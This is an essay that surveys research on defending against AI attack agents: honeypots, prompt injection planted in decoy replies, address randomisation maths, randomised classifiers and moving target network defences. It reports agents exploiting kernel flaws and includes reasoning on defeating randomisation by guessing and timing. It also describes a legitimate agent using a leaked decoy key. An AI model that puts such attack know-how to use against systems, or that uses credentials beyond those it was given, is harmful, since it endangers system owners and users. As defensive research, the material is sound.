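Some expected AI attackers to be easier to deceive because of how agents work. An agent sends a command and adds the reply to the text its model uses to choose the next command, so false replies go straight into the model's reasoning. Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, identified other weaknesses that defenders could exploit, including biases, limited memory and flaws in how models split up text. Defenders can also use a fake server for *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in its replies that the model may obey. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) dates the first honeypots of this kind to late 2024, when two groups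 built honeypots that got attacking agents to expose or sabotage themselves. In an early test in *Perry* (2025), an AI attacker wasted about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys, though the test had only ten trials per condition.

AI could also make the decoys better. A real server makes a convincing honeypot, but an intruder may take it over and use it to attack others. A simulated one is safer but soon runs out of plausible answers. Bridges and Mitchell (2025), in *SoK*, explain that language models seemed to offer a solution because they can improvise replies without giving the intruder a real machine.

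There were also good reasons to expect that false information would not protect the weaker side. Developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. Ghifiardi notes that an agent with a working route to its goal has no need to explore, so it may never meet a decoy placed beside that route. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) criticises earlier work for treating an attacker's ability to spot deception as fixed, when an agent could investigate whether a target is fake before attacking it. An agent could also draw on published research, such as a survey cited by Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) in *Rouxii*, which identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet by sending each a single packet.

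Slowing an attacker down may also matter less when the attacker is an AI. An hour lost in a honeypot would cost the attacker roughly $10, based on the hourly cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through the Zero Energy network.

AI agents may weaken the assumption that only intruders touch decoys. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent already had the correct key but used a decoy key that looked leaked, and the defence locked the agent out. A hospital that gives its staff AI assistants would have to treat a decoy alarm as strong evidence of an intruder rather than proof.

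## The view that randomisation adds little and repair does the work

Sceptics would rather fix the flaw that lets an intruder in, because secret arrangements and decoys leave it in place. Their most careful argument concerns moving target defence. In 2011 Evans and colleagues sorted attacks on randomised systems into five classes and worked out how much harder each becomes if the defender keeps changing the randomisation key. They found that changing the key makes three of the five little or no harder.

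### Address space randomisation

The main example is *address space randomisation*, which is built into most operating systems. A running program keeps its instructions and data at numbered addresses in memory, and this defence randomises those addresses. Many attacks use a programming error to make the program jump to an address the attacker chose. If every copy of the program has the same layout, an attacker can work out the right address once and use it everywhere. When the addresses are random, the attacker has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program instead of giving the attacker control.

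The simplest versions move each large area of memory as a block, so every address inside it shifts by the same secret amount. An attacker's old list of addresses no longer works, but an attacker who learns the new address of one item can correct the rest of the list for that block.

The PaX project brought this defence to Linux in 2000, and Windows followed in 2007. It slows programs little and uses little extra memory. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, added it to a small operating system for cloud servers and found that boot time, running time and memory use stayed about the same. Evans and colleagues mostly question the further step of changing the addresses repeatedly while the program runs.

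### Attacks that do not need the key

A *circumvention attack* exploits something that the defender has not randomised. SQL injection gets past memory randomisation this way, and so do attacks on parts of memory that remain at fixed addresses. When Evans and colleagues wrote, Apple's Snow Leopard randomised its shared libraries but not a program's own code, and Windows 7 and Ubuntu randomised that code only if the program's developers had enabled this.

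The FreeBSD operating system still does not randomise the location of its kernel, the core of the system. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that the Anthropic model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and used it to take complete control of a machine, with no human help after the first request. Because the kernel's location was not randomised, the model did not have to discover any secret addresses.

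A program that scrambles its own data must also be able to unscramble it, so the running program contains both the key and the code that uses it. In a *deputy attack*, the attacker gets the program to apply the key without ever learning it. Changing the key often wouldn't help, because the program would have each new key too.

Re-randomisation does nothing against either kind of attack.

### Guessing the key

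A *brute-force attack* tries one key after another until one works. Changing the key between guesses only doubles the average number of guesses the attacker needs.

Suppose the key has n bits, so there are 2^n possibilities. If the key stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong guess. The right key is equally likely to be anywhere on the attacker's list, so the search takes (2^n + 1)/2 guesses on average. If the defender draws a new key at random after every guess, wrong guesses no longer rule anything out. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/2^n, and the average rises to 2^n guesses. That is just under twice as many, about the same gain as making a fixed key one bit longer. Changing the key more than once per guess adds nothing.

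Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) derived this result in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* and carried out the 216-second attack on a 16-bit layout. They expected to need about 32,768 guesses against a fixed layout. Changing the layout after each guess would have doubled this to 65,536 and raised the time to a little over seven minutes.

The 216 seconds is the average of only ten trials, which ranged from 29 to 810 seconds. A critic on the security mailing list Dailydave called the conditions unrealistic because the attack relied on a server that accepted 150 connections at once. That was the server's default setting, but the attack would probably have taken longer against other kinds of server. The objection doesn't affect the factor of two, which depends only on counting guesses.

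A defender might also notice the thousands of crashes that wrong guesses cause. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much, because an administrator can't diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a server that shuts itself down after a few crashes lets anyone take it offline. If an alarm goes off at ten crashes a minute, an attacker can avoid it by making nine guesses a minute, but the average search then takes two and a half days. Even this crude alarm would therefore delay the attacker far longer than re-randomisation does.

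Making the random key longer helps much more than changing it often. Shacham and colleagues recommended moving to 64-bit machines, which they expected to leave at least 40 bits for randomisation. *LIPPEN* (2026) gives a lower figure for ordinary address randomisation, 19 to 28 bits. At the speed of the 2004 attack, breaking 19 bits would take about half an hour on average, and breaking 28 bits would take about ten days. Morpheus, a design that also re-randomises while the program runs, reaches 60 bits, which would take more than 100 million years to break, but it needs special hardware.

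Attackers can also make a key effectively shorter. If one attack works for any of 128 neighbouring positions, each guess covers 128 possibilities and the key loses seven bits. Evans and colleagues call this *entropy reduction* and group it with brute force, because in both cases re-randomisation at most doubles the attacker's work.

### Learning the key

A *probing attack* gets a program to leak information about how it is arranged, such as a memory address in an error message. In *HAVE* (2026), an attack without such a leak went from succeeding every time to failing in all 100 trials when the strongest protections were on. An attack that used a leak still worked 33 per cent of the time, although it took 71 milliseconds instead of 9. The strongest protections included more than randomisation, so randomisation may not be the only cause of the failures.

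The FreeBSD attack also used a leak. The model needed two facts about the server that together had 2^32 possible values. It found that anyone could query the server for enough information to work out one fact and closely estimate the other, which left only a few guesses. The attacker's advantage was in discovery and inference, and 32 bits of uncertainty offered almost no protection against that.

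Re-randomisation can stop a probing attack if the key changes after an address leaks but before the attacker uses that address. Software can turn a leaked address into a finished attack automatically, so the defender has only about two network round trips to change the key. Evans and colleagues thought that changing keys this often would use too many resources for most services.

Re-randomisation can help a great deal against an *incremental attack*, in which the attacker learns the key one piece at a time. Evans and colleagues give the example of *instruction set randomisation*, which scrambles a program's instructions with a secret key so that an outsider's code turns into nonsense when it runs. Attackers can sometimes find this key piece by piece, because the server behaves differently when one piece is right. Similarly, if a four-digit combination lock clicked at each correct digit, a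 thief would need at most 40 tries to open it, instead of 10,000.

An attacker that must guess a whole four-byte key at once faces about 4.3 billion possibilities, because each byte has 256 possible values. If it can test one byte at a time, it needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes, and 4 × 128.5 = 514 on average.

Now suppose the defender changes the key after every 100 probes, so the attacker has to start again. The attacker succeeds only if all four correct guesses fall within the same 100 probes. There are 100 × 99 × 98 × 97 / 24 = 3,921,225 ways to choose which four probes are correct, and each corresponds to exactly one of the 256^4 possible keys. The attacker therefore has about a 0.09 per cent chance of success against each key, and needs about 1,100 keys, or 110,000 probes, on average.

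Suppose the key has b pieces with s possible values each, and N(L) keys take exactly L probes to find. The chance of needing exactly L probes is then N(L)/s^b. Adding this up for every L up to the number of probes the attacker can make before the key changes gives the success rate per key.

The times in the table assume about 150 probes a second, the average rate in the 2004 attack.

| When the defender changes the key | Chance of success per key | Average number of probes | Average time |
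|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Certain | 514 | 3 seconds |
| Every 100 probes | 1 in 1,100 | 110,000 | 12 minutes |
| Every 50 probes | 1 in 19,000 | 930,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Every 25 probes | 1 in 340,000 | 8.5 million | 16 hours |
| Every 4 probes | 1 in 4.3 billion | 17 billion | 3.6 years |

Evans and colleagues consider changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because an attacker that keeps probing soon has more than a 90 per cent chance of success. Changing it every 4 or 25 messages seemed to them to add far too much overhead. But they also cite an experiment in which replacing such keys every 100 milliseconds slowed the program by an average of only 14 per cent.

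The protection this gives depends heavily on the attacker's speed. At 150 probes a second, an attacker would get about 15 probes at each key, and an attack would take three and a half days on average. An attacker ten times as fast would need about 20 seconds, less than a ten-thousandth of the time, because all four correct guesses have to be made while the same key is in use.

Instead of changing the key on a timer, the defender could change it after every crash, since most wrong guesses crash the program. The attacker would then need four correct guesses in a row, which takes about 4.3 billion probes on average, as many as if the key could not be guessed in parts. Evans and colleagues warn that a sophisticated attacker may find a probe that doesn't cause a crash, and suggest changing keys both after crashes and on a timer.

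### Randomised classifiers

Machine learning researchers have also found randomness disappointing. An attacker can often fool an AI classifier by changing its input slightly, for example by adding harmless features to a malicious program until a malware detector classifies it as safe. Researchers tried to prevent this with many defences that add random noise to each input before classifying it.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argued in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomisation can make matters worse. They named the problem the "nag factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomised classifier catches a certain malicious input 99 per cent of the time, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it through at least once. If the classifier instead draws its noise once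 and keeps it, that chance is only 1 per cent, because all 100 tries give the same result.

Lucas and colleagues also built fixed-noise versions of three randomised image classifiers and attacked both versions of each. For two of the three, the fixed version held up about as well as the original, though one of them had to average over at least five noisy copies of each image to do so. The third, DiffPure, classified 88 per cent of attacked images correctly with random noise but only 67 per cent with a single fixed pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised this to 83 per cent, and cycling through three raised it to 88, so DiffPure benefited from variation even when it was predictable.

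Their case against randomness has limits. One of the three defences has a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the noise is random. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that randomness helps against attackers who can't see inside the model and have to refine their input by trial and error. The nag factor depends on attackers being able to retry easily and safely, so it would matter much less if a few failed attempts got them blocked.

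Moving target defences for malware detectors have had similar trouble. These defences switch between several classifiers or replace them, so that an attacker can't tailor its malware to any one of them. Rashid and Such tested four such defences in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, using two collections of Android programs and one of Windows programs. They trained models to imitate the detector, altered the malware until most of the imitations failed to detect it, and then tried it on the real detector. The highest evasion rates were 96 per cent on the Android data and 42 per cent on the Windows data.

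Two of the four defences barely changed in practice. DeepMTD made new classifiers only when it had been idle for some time, and MTDeep was supposed to choose among its classifiers at random but always picked the same one. Morphence replaced its classifiers after a set number of queries. Rashid and Such could estimate that number by submitting the same program thousands of times and watching for the verdict to change. An attacker who knows the number can finish the attack before Morphence replaces its classifiers.

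StratDef, which combined different types of classifier and actually varied which one it used, did best overall. On the Windows data, malware that had fooled StratDef once fooled it again only about half the time, while malware that had fooled any of the other defences fooled the same defence again every time. But an attacker with access to StratDef's training data could often get past it. Rashid and Such still think moving target defences could work for malware detection. They advise designers to check that their defences do move, and to assume, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, that settings such as the number of queries will leak. Morphence violated that principle because its protection depended on a fixed setting that anyone could measure.

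### AI agents against randomised memory

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) tested whether AI agents could get past memory randomisation and similar protections. The agents attacked a small JavaScript interpreter through a previously unknown flaw. The six scenarios included various modern protections, and some conditions ruled out attacks that relied on fixed memory positions. The agents produced more than 40 working attacks, and those built on GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios.

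*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test called ExploitBench. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, and replays each attack on several randomised memory layouts, so an attack that works for only one layout fails. Claude Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine through 21 of the 41 flaws. The best result for any other model was two. To pass, Mythos Preview must have written attacks that detect the layout as they run. However, the test gave the model each flaw and its repair, so it didn't have to find the flaws first.

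*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how much protections contribute, because it can switch them on and off. It contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. With the standard protections off, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of them within two hours each, and GPT-5.5 for 120. Turning the protections on reduced the success rates substantially but not to zero. The protections include address randomisation but also measures such as a sandbox that confines the JavaScript engine. The developers of both models have since released stronger ones, so the counts would probably be higher with the models available in late 2026.

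Carlini and colleagues narrow the sceptics' claim by distinguishing protections that merely make an attack tedious from hard barriers. They expect the tedious kind to weaken considerably, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and in bulk. But they class randomisation of the kernel's addresses as a hard barrier that is still worth having, because an attacker who can overwrite kernel memory has to find another flaw that reveals the layout. Mythos Preview managed this on Linux in nearly a dozen cases by chaining two, three or four flaws, but only when it already had an ordinary user's access to the machine. It also found many flaws that an attacker could trigger from outside, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working attack. They credit Linux's layered defences as a whole, so this result doesn't show what randomisation would achieve alone.

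In these cases, randomisation made the attacker find two flaws instead of one. How much that helps depends on how many flaws are left, and therefore on how well the defender or its suppliers repair flaws.

### The case for repair

Evans and colleagues call randomisation promising and don't conclude that defenders should give it up, so the claim that repair provides most of the protection needs further support. Some comes from the British and American cyber agencies, which both found that AI-run attacks in late 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses. Fixing one of those weaknesses stops fast attackers as surely as slow ones, and the defender doesn't have to keep anything secret.

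AI has made flaws much cheaper to find, which weakens the usual objection to relying on repair, that nobody can fix a flaw they don't know about. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. It found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash the machine, along with several dozen other problems. A small hospital wouldn't pay for such a search, but its software suppliers could, and all their customers would benefit.

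Fixing the flaws takes longer than finding them. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found, partly because human experts were checking the most serious reports before passing them on. A patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 publicly known Linux flaws, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to exploit these succeeded. A hospital that installs updates once a month could therefore be exposed for weeks to a flaw its supplier has already fixed.

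This delay is the best argument for using randomisation as well as repair. Address randomisation is already in place when someone discovers a new flaw, and it works even if no one at the hospital knows about the flaw.

### Combining defences and running copies in parallel

Evans and colleagues also suggest ways to strengthen randomisation, such as combining several kinds. Suppose a system randomises its addresses with 24 bits and also scrambles its instructions with a key that an attacker could guess one byte at a time. If the attacker can test the address and the first byte of the key separately, it has to search at most 2^24 + 2^8 possibilities, or about 16.8 million. But if a wrong guess at either one causes the same crash, the attacker can't tell which was wrong and has to get both right at once, which raises the maximum to 2^24 × 2^8, or about 4.3 billion.

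The possibilities multiply only if the attacker has to defeat both defences together. Scrambling instructions doesn't hinder an attack that reuses the program's own code, so the system still has only 24 bits of randomness against it. Evans and colleagues add that combining defences carelessly may create openings that neither had alone.

*N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes another approach, which needs no secret. It runs two or more copies of a program side by side, arranged differently, and sends every input to all of them. In a simple version, every address begins with 0 in one copy and with 1 in the other. Normal requests produce the same result in both. An attack that contains a particular memory address can be valid in only one copy, so the other fails. A monitor detects the difference and restarts both copies before the attacker receives any output.

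Guessing and probing don't help the attacker here because there is no key to find. The attacker can know exactly how both copies are arranged and still be unable to write one input that works on both. The defence passes Kerckhoffs's test without relying on unpredictability, which partly supports the sceptics. It is closer to repair, since it blocks a whole class of attacks whether or not anyone has found the flaws behind them.

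The guarantee covers only attacks that depend on something that differs between the copies. An attack that relies on the distance between two items in memory may still work on both, because that distance can be the same in each. The copies also have to behave identically on legitimate requests, which is difficult when a program does several things at once in an order that can vary. The computer has to process every request at least twice, and an attack the monitor catches can still interrupt the service. Polinsky, Martin and colleagues proposed a version for web servers with a setting that lets administrators choose between less computation and longer-lasting protection.

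Parallel copies could also use the tagged database commands that might have stopped the SQL injection in Argentina. If each of two copies accepted only commands with its own tag, an intruder's command could carry the right tag for only one of them. That should have exposed the attack even if both tags were public.

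## Can a defence change faster than an AI attacker acts?

Re-randomisation can slow an attacker who is guessing a key piece by piece, but most moving target defences for networks have a simpler aim, which is to make the attacker's knowledge out of date before the attacker uses it. Supporters think a defender can do this by changing the network often enough, but sceptics doubt that such frequent changes are practical once attackers are fast.

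### The MTD-Playground experiment

*MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) studied this question on a small emulated company network. The network had a public web server, an internal application server, a database of sensitive records, an ordinary workstation and the attacker's machine, joined by four switches. Every 10, 20 or 30 seconds, a central program called the controller randomly picked one of the available paths for traffic between the machines, while their addresses stayed the same. The attacker knew that the network had a changing defence, but not the network's layout or when the changes happened.

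In all three attacks in the study, the attacker tries to steal the contents of the database. In the first, the attacker exploits a flaw to run code on the web server, scans for the application server, breaks into it and goes on to the database. The second uses *server-side request forgery*, which makes the web server send requests to internal machines that trust it, so the attacker needs one fewer scan. The third starts with a stolen password, which makes each break-in a little quicker.

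The table gives the reported success rates.

| Attack | No changes | Every 30 seconds | Every 20 seconds | Every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code run on the web server | 100% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| Forged requests | 100% | 73% | 60% | 20% |
| Stolen password | 100% | 64% | 49% | 16% |

Farhad and colleagues calculated these success rates from a formula, as they state in an appendix, although the figures look like counts of successful break-ins. They also ran the attacks with real network traffic and measured how long various steps took. But they describe only ten runs, and a count over ten runs can't produce a success rate of 4 per cent.

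### The timing formula

Let T be the time between changes and w the time the attacker needs to scout a target and exploit it. An attacker that starts at a random moment succeeds only if at least w seconds remain before the next change. This is true for T − w seconds out of every T, so the chance that its reconnaissance is still valid is

(T − w)/T

or zero if w is longer than T.

Farhad and colleagues set w at 8 seconds, 3 for scouting and 5 for the exploit. With changes every 10 seconds, the scouting is valid (10 − 8)/10, or 20 per cent, of the time. The attack that runs code on the web server has to scout twice, once for the application server and once for the database, so its chance of success is 0.2² = 4 per cent. Forged requests remove one of these steps, which raises the chance to 20 per cent. The stolen password cuts w to 6 seconds, so the chance is 0.4² = 16 per cent. The other figures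 in the table are calculated the same way.

The result depends heavily on the choice of w. Most of the scans that Farhad and colleagues timed took between 15 and 21 seconds, not 3. If scouting took 20 seconds, w would be 25 seconds, and the attacker would never succeed against changes every 10 or 20 seconds. Farhad and colleagues also tried other values of w. With changes every 10 seconds, the success rate of the first attack falls from 25 per cent when w is 5 seconds to zero when w is 11.

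The reported times to complete an attack come from a formula too. For the first attack, the time rises from 63 seconds without the defence to 311 seconds with changes every 10 seconds. But the undefended scans and data theft add up to only about 50 seconds, and the 63 matches the slower scans recorded with the defence on. Some other figures look scaled rather than measured. For example, at all three intervals, one scan in the forged-request attack takes 30 per cent as long as the same scan in the first attack, to the hundredth of a second.

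A new path also might not stop an intruder who already knows a server's address. Farhad and colleagues report that no change interrupted legitimate service, so an intruder's connections might have continued too. The researchers work out what would happen if every change forced the attacker to scout again, but they give little evidence that path changes do so.

### A faster attacker

The formula still applies to any defence where each change makes the attacker start again. Only the ratio of w to T matters, so making the attacker ten times faster has the same effect as changing the defence a tenth as often.

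| Attacker's speed | Time needed (w) | Chance of valid reconnaissance, changes every 10 seconds | Success over two stages | Interval that restores 20% validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 8 seconds | 20% | 4% | 10 seconds |
| Twice as fast | 4 seconds | 60% | 36% | 5 seconds |
| Ten times as fast | 0.8 seconds | 92% | 85% | 1 second |
| A hundred times as fast | 0.08 seconds | 99% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

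Doubling the attacker's speed makes it nine times as likely to succeed, so a defence that looks strong against today's attackers can fail once they become modestly faster. Longer attacks favour the defender somewhat. If an attack had ten such stages, the attacker that is ten times as fast would have only about a 43 per cent chance of getting through all of them without a failure.

However, few attackers would give up after one failure. Even on Farhad and colleagues' figures, the attacker with a 4 per cent chance gets the data after about five minutes if it keeps trying. It may need much less time against a fixed timer. Suppose it makes one 8-second attempt after another while the defence changes every 10 seconds. Each attempt starts 2 seconds earlier in the cycle than the last, so by the fifth at the latest, one will start early enough to finish before the defence changes. Each stage therefore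 takes at most 40 seconds, and 24 on average.

An attacker that can tell when a change happens does better still, because it can start immediately afterwards and finish with 2 seconds to spare every time. Farhad and colleagues conclude that the interval between changes has to be shorter than the time the attacker needs, but even their fastest setting, 10 seconds, is longer than their attacker's 8. Their attacker did not know the schedule, but relying on that is risky. The interval is part of the method, so by Kerckhoffs's principle it will leak, and an attacker may also be able to measure it, as happened with the malware detector Morphence.

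The defender can fix this by making the timing random as well. If a change is equally likely at every moment and comes once every 10 seconds on average, an attacker that needs 8 seconds succeeds with probability e^(−8/10), or about 45 per cent, whenever it starts. This is worse for the defender than fixed timing if the attacker ignores the timing, since it would then succeed only 20 per cent of the time, but far better if the attacker watches for changes, since it would then always succeed against fixed timing. Random timing hardly helps against a much faster attacker, though, since one that needs 0.8 seconds still succeeds 92 per cent of the time.

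### How fast AI attackers are

Most published timings of AI attacks are much longer than 8 seconds. The survey *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes RapidPen, an AI agent that took 200 to 400 seconds to gain control of a command line on its target. The intruder in Argentina needed 90 minutes to find and exploit a flaw. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) describes an intrusion by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed around 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. If several agents were working at once, each averaged more than 22 seconds between actions.

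But these figures do not measure w, which is only the time between learning a fact and using it. An agent that scanned for a server, thought for 22 seconds and then attacked would be too slow for a defence that changed every 10 seconds. The same agent could instead write a short program that scans and then attacks immediately. Then w would depend on the speed of the computer and the network, and could be well under a second for a simple exploit. Such programs existed long before AI agents, so AI may matter less for speed than for letting an unskilled intruder write a program suited to an unfamiliar network.

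AI does make whole intrusions faster. Lorica also cites a company break-in where AI cut about two weeks of human work to less than ten hours. Hourly address changes might have caused a human team a lot of trouble over those two weeks, but the AI-assisted intruders would have faced at most ten.

### What it costs to change faster

In Farhad and colleagues' small network, the defence added moderate overhead. Changing paths every 10 seconds raised the controller's processor use from 7.6 to 14.9 per cent and its memory use from 21 to 37 per cent. The delay in reaching the web server from outside rose from 5.2 to 9.1 milliseconds, which nobody would notice. Traffic between the application server and the database got faster. Farhad and colleagues attribute this to shorter paths, although they list the same number of steps with and without the defence.

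The paper combines these effects into an overall overhead of 4.9 per cent at every interval, but the numbers used in that calculation match its 30-second measurements. The same calculation with measurements from the 10-second interval, which protects best, gives about 23 per cent.

Larger networks need more work for each change. *Resource versus Responsiveness* (Chakkour, Biswas and Gudla, 2026) describes an emulated campus with 500 machines, each given a new address once a minute. The controller has to update all 500 each time, so its regular workload is inversely proportional to the time between changes. Changing addresses every second would require 60 times as much of this work.

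Chakkour and colleagues tested only the one-minute interval, and their settings would not allow changes every second. Their controller updates 20 machines at a time and pauses for 150 milliseconds between batches, so a full change takes at least 3.6 seconds. It also leaves each retired address unused for 30 seconds. At one change a second, 15,000 addresses would be waiting for reuse, but the pool holds only 6,000. A defender could shorten the pauses and enlarge the pool, but would still have to supply the extra computing power.

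The controller software also made a large difference. A new connection took less than 0.2 milliseconds on average with two of the three programs tested, but 16 milliseconds with the third, Ryu, because requests had to wait while it was changing addresses. Ryu's longest delay in processing a request was about a second. A small organisation might still choose Ryu because it used far less memory than the other two.

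None of the three programs broke a connection that was already carrying data. The controller lets established connections keep using the old address, so a doctor can go on reading a patient's file while the server changes address. An intruder's connection would presumably survive too, so the attacker would only have to connect before the next change and could then take as long as it needed to carry out the exploit.

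Cutting every connection at each change would close that gap, but it would also disrupt legitimate users. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) rejects fixed intervals because each change would interrupt live vehicle-charging sessions, the same harm that the attack causes. Its system makes changes only when it detects an attack, which spares users regular interruptions but makes the defence dependent on detection.

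Older networks may not be able to change quickly. Li (2026), in *LLM*, mentions an early system that used the ordinary mechanism for assigning addresses and could change them at most once every 15 minutes. An attacker that needs 8 seconds to act would still have valid information 99 per cent of the time.

### Tests with AI agents

No published experiment appears to have tested AI agents against a network protected by a moving target defence that changes during the attack. *ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes that researchers typically test AI attackers on static targets that neither detect attacks nor respond to them. A few researchers have begun to add opposition. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an unopposed AI attacker captured all six targets in one simulated network and 20 of 30 in another, and the researchers then set AI defenders against it. Those defenders were agents actively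 protecting the machines, so the experiment did not test a defence that changes addresses at random on a schedule.

The nearest test changed the addresses between attacks instead of during them. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Lukáš, Shin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company network with two groups of five machines. The attacker started on an office machine and had 100 steps to find a server holding valuable data, break into it and send the data to the internet. The researchers trained several kinds of agent on five versions of the network that differed only in their addresses, then tested the agents on a sixth.

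One trained agent won every game on the five versions it had practised on but none on the sixth, because it treated the same situation as new when only the addresses differed. A language-model agent with no training on the network won 250 of its 263 games on the sixth version, in about 31 steps on average. It read the addresses it found and used them, so the change did not matter. Another trained agent, which described machines by features such as their open services instead of by address, won about 66 per cent. An agent that chose its actions at random won 6 per cent.

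So occasionally renumbering a network can defeat software that has memorised it, but probably not a language model, which can map the network again. It is unclear whether renumbering during an attack would work better. In 12 of its 13 losses, the language-model agent used up its allowance of invalid actions, and it repeated itself more in the games it lost. Addresses that kept going out of date might make such failures more common. But the agent could see the outcomes of its last ten actions, and a more capable one might notice the change and scan again.

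### The quality of the research

The evidence on moving target defence against any kind of attacker is fairly weak. Farhad and colleagues compared 15 earlier studies of network defences and found that no two used the same test set-up. Most tested one type of attack, usually scanning or flooding a network with traffic, and only two modelled an attack with several stages. About 70 per cent reported how accurate the attacker's reconnaissance was, but each defined accuracy differently. All the studies discussed the load on the controller, but none measured its processor or memory use. So it is hard to tell whether one defence did better than another because of its design or because of the test.

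Many of the test networks are also tiny. Li's had eight machines, three switches and 256 addresses, and the attacks were scripted scans. Li's defence reverses the usual roles by predicting which addresses the attacker will scan next and moving the machines elsewhere. The "LLM" in the paper's title stands for this moving target defence, which uses a small neural network, not a large language model. Li acknowledges that random scanning is inherently unpredictable, so an attacker can defeat the prediction by choosing addresses at random, as a player can in matching pennies.

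Chakkour and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 80 moving target systems for networks with a central controller. But in 2016, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories observed in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* that more than ten years of work had produced only a few widely adopted moving target defences of any kind, most notably address space randomisation. They suspected that the others broke things that users and administrators depended on, so the gain in security was not worth the inconvenience.

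Address space randomisation avoids most of these problems. Its estimated overhead for users is less than 1 per cent, and people can use a program without knowing where it sits in memory. It also doesn't have to change faster than an attacker acts, because an operating system normally picks the layout once, when the program starts, and relies on the attacker not knowing it. Its success is therefore poor evidence that a defender can change a system faster than a fast attacker can act.

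The Sandia researchers also mention a mathematical model of two defences, shuffling addresses and setting up honeypots. In the model, honeypots protected the network better than shuffling did, and using both worked best.

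## Do decoys stop AI attackers or only reveal them?

The mathematical model that ranked honeypots above address shuffling did not include AI agents. Researchers have since tested decoys on AI agents many times. Some experiments measured whether the agents pursue the decoys, some whether the decoys keep them away from the real asset, and some whether the decoys expose them in time.

### Do AI agents take the bait?

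*Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026) describes a study called Honeyquest for LLMs, in which 21 language models from ten providers answered a questionnaire that Kahlhofer and colleagues had given to 47 people. Each model read 174 short texts and marked lines to attack or lines it judged to be traps. The study collected 10,962 answers, or three per model for each text. Prinos, Brush and Denton all work for Horizon3.ai, a company that sells security testing.

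The models fell for the traps 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people. Rates for individual models ranged from 61 to 92 per cent. Models attacked conspicuous fake passwords and keys most often, 83 to 100 per cent of the time, while people recognised the same bait as a trap about half the time.

Many models attacked traps they had noticed. When a model's written reasoning identified a trap, the model attacked it anyway 73 per cent of the time and avoided it 20 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98 per cent of its reasoning and fell for 73 per cent of the traps. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned traps in 10 per cent of its reasoning and fell for 68 per cent, so noticing traps seems to have made little difference.

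This may be weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because marking a line in a questionnaire has no consequences. The models also marked 77.6 per cent of the real weaknesses, against 44 per cent for people, so they marked far more of everything. One model wrote that an absurdly old server version might be a honeypot but was worth probing. That is a sensible choice unless probing sets off an alarm.

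The 73 per cent may also include cases that don't belong. In one example of a model that sees a trap and springs it, Kimi K2.5 flagged two lines as bait and then attacked a third, which was also a trap but which it hadn't flagged.

hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, adds that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory, and that the questions covered only the scouting stage of an attack.

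The study also tested whether decoys draw attention away from real weaknesses. The models showed a difference of 9.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant, compared with a 22 per cent reduction in people. Prinos and colleagues think this is because an AI agent can go after the decoy and the real weakness at once. They advise defenders to use decoys to detect AI attackers rather than to distract them.

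In live attacks, agents often ignore bait. Ghifiardi set an agent with a small model (9.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to steal records from a mock service. The decoys included a backup file with a fake key, but a debugging page leaked the real key. The agent read the real key, took the records in six requests and never looked at a decoy. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each of two sets of decoys, so the result shows that decoys can fail but doesn't measure how often they do.

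*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with 13 fixed lures and six models. On average, the lures affected an agent's behaviour in fewer than a fifth of its steps. Agents ignored six lures that didn't fit what they were looking for at the time, and dropped five after one or two checks. They ignored the other two because they already had a real attack under way.

These results are compatible with the questionnaire, where the models had no attack of their own under way to pursue instead.

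### Does the bait protect the real target?

Early evidence that decoys stop AI attackers came from *Perry*. The attacker, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stole data in two of ten attempts without decoys and in none of ten against each of three decoy defences. That is too few attempts to show an effect. If decoys made no difference, both thefts would still fall in the undefended group by chance about one time in four when it is compared with a single defended group, and about one time in 17 when it is compared with all three. The attacker was also weak by late 2026 standards, since it failed in eight of ten attempts even without decoys.

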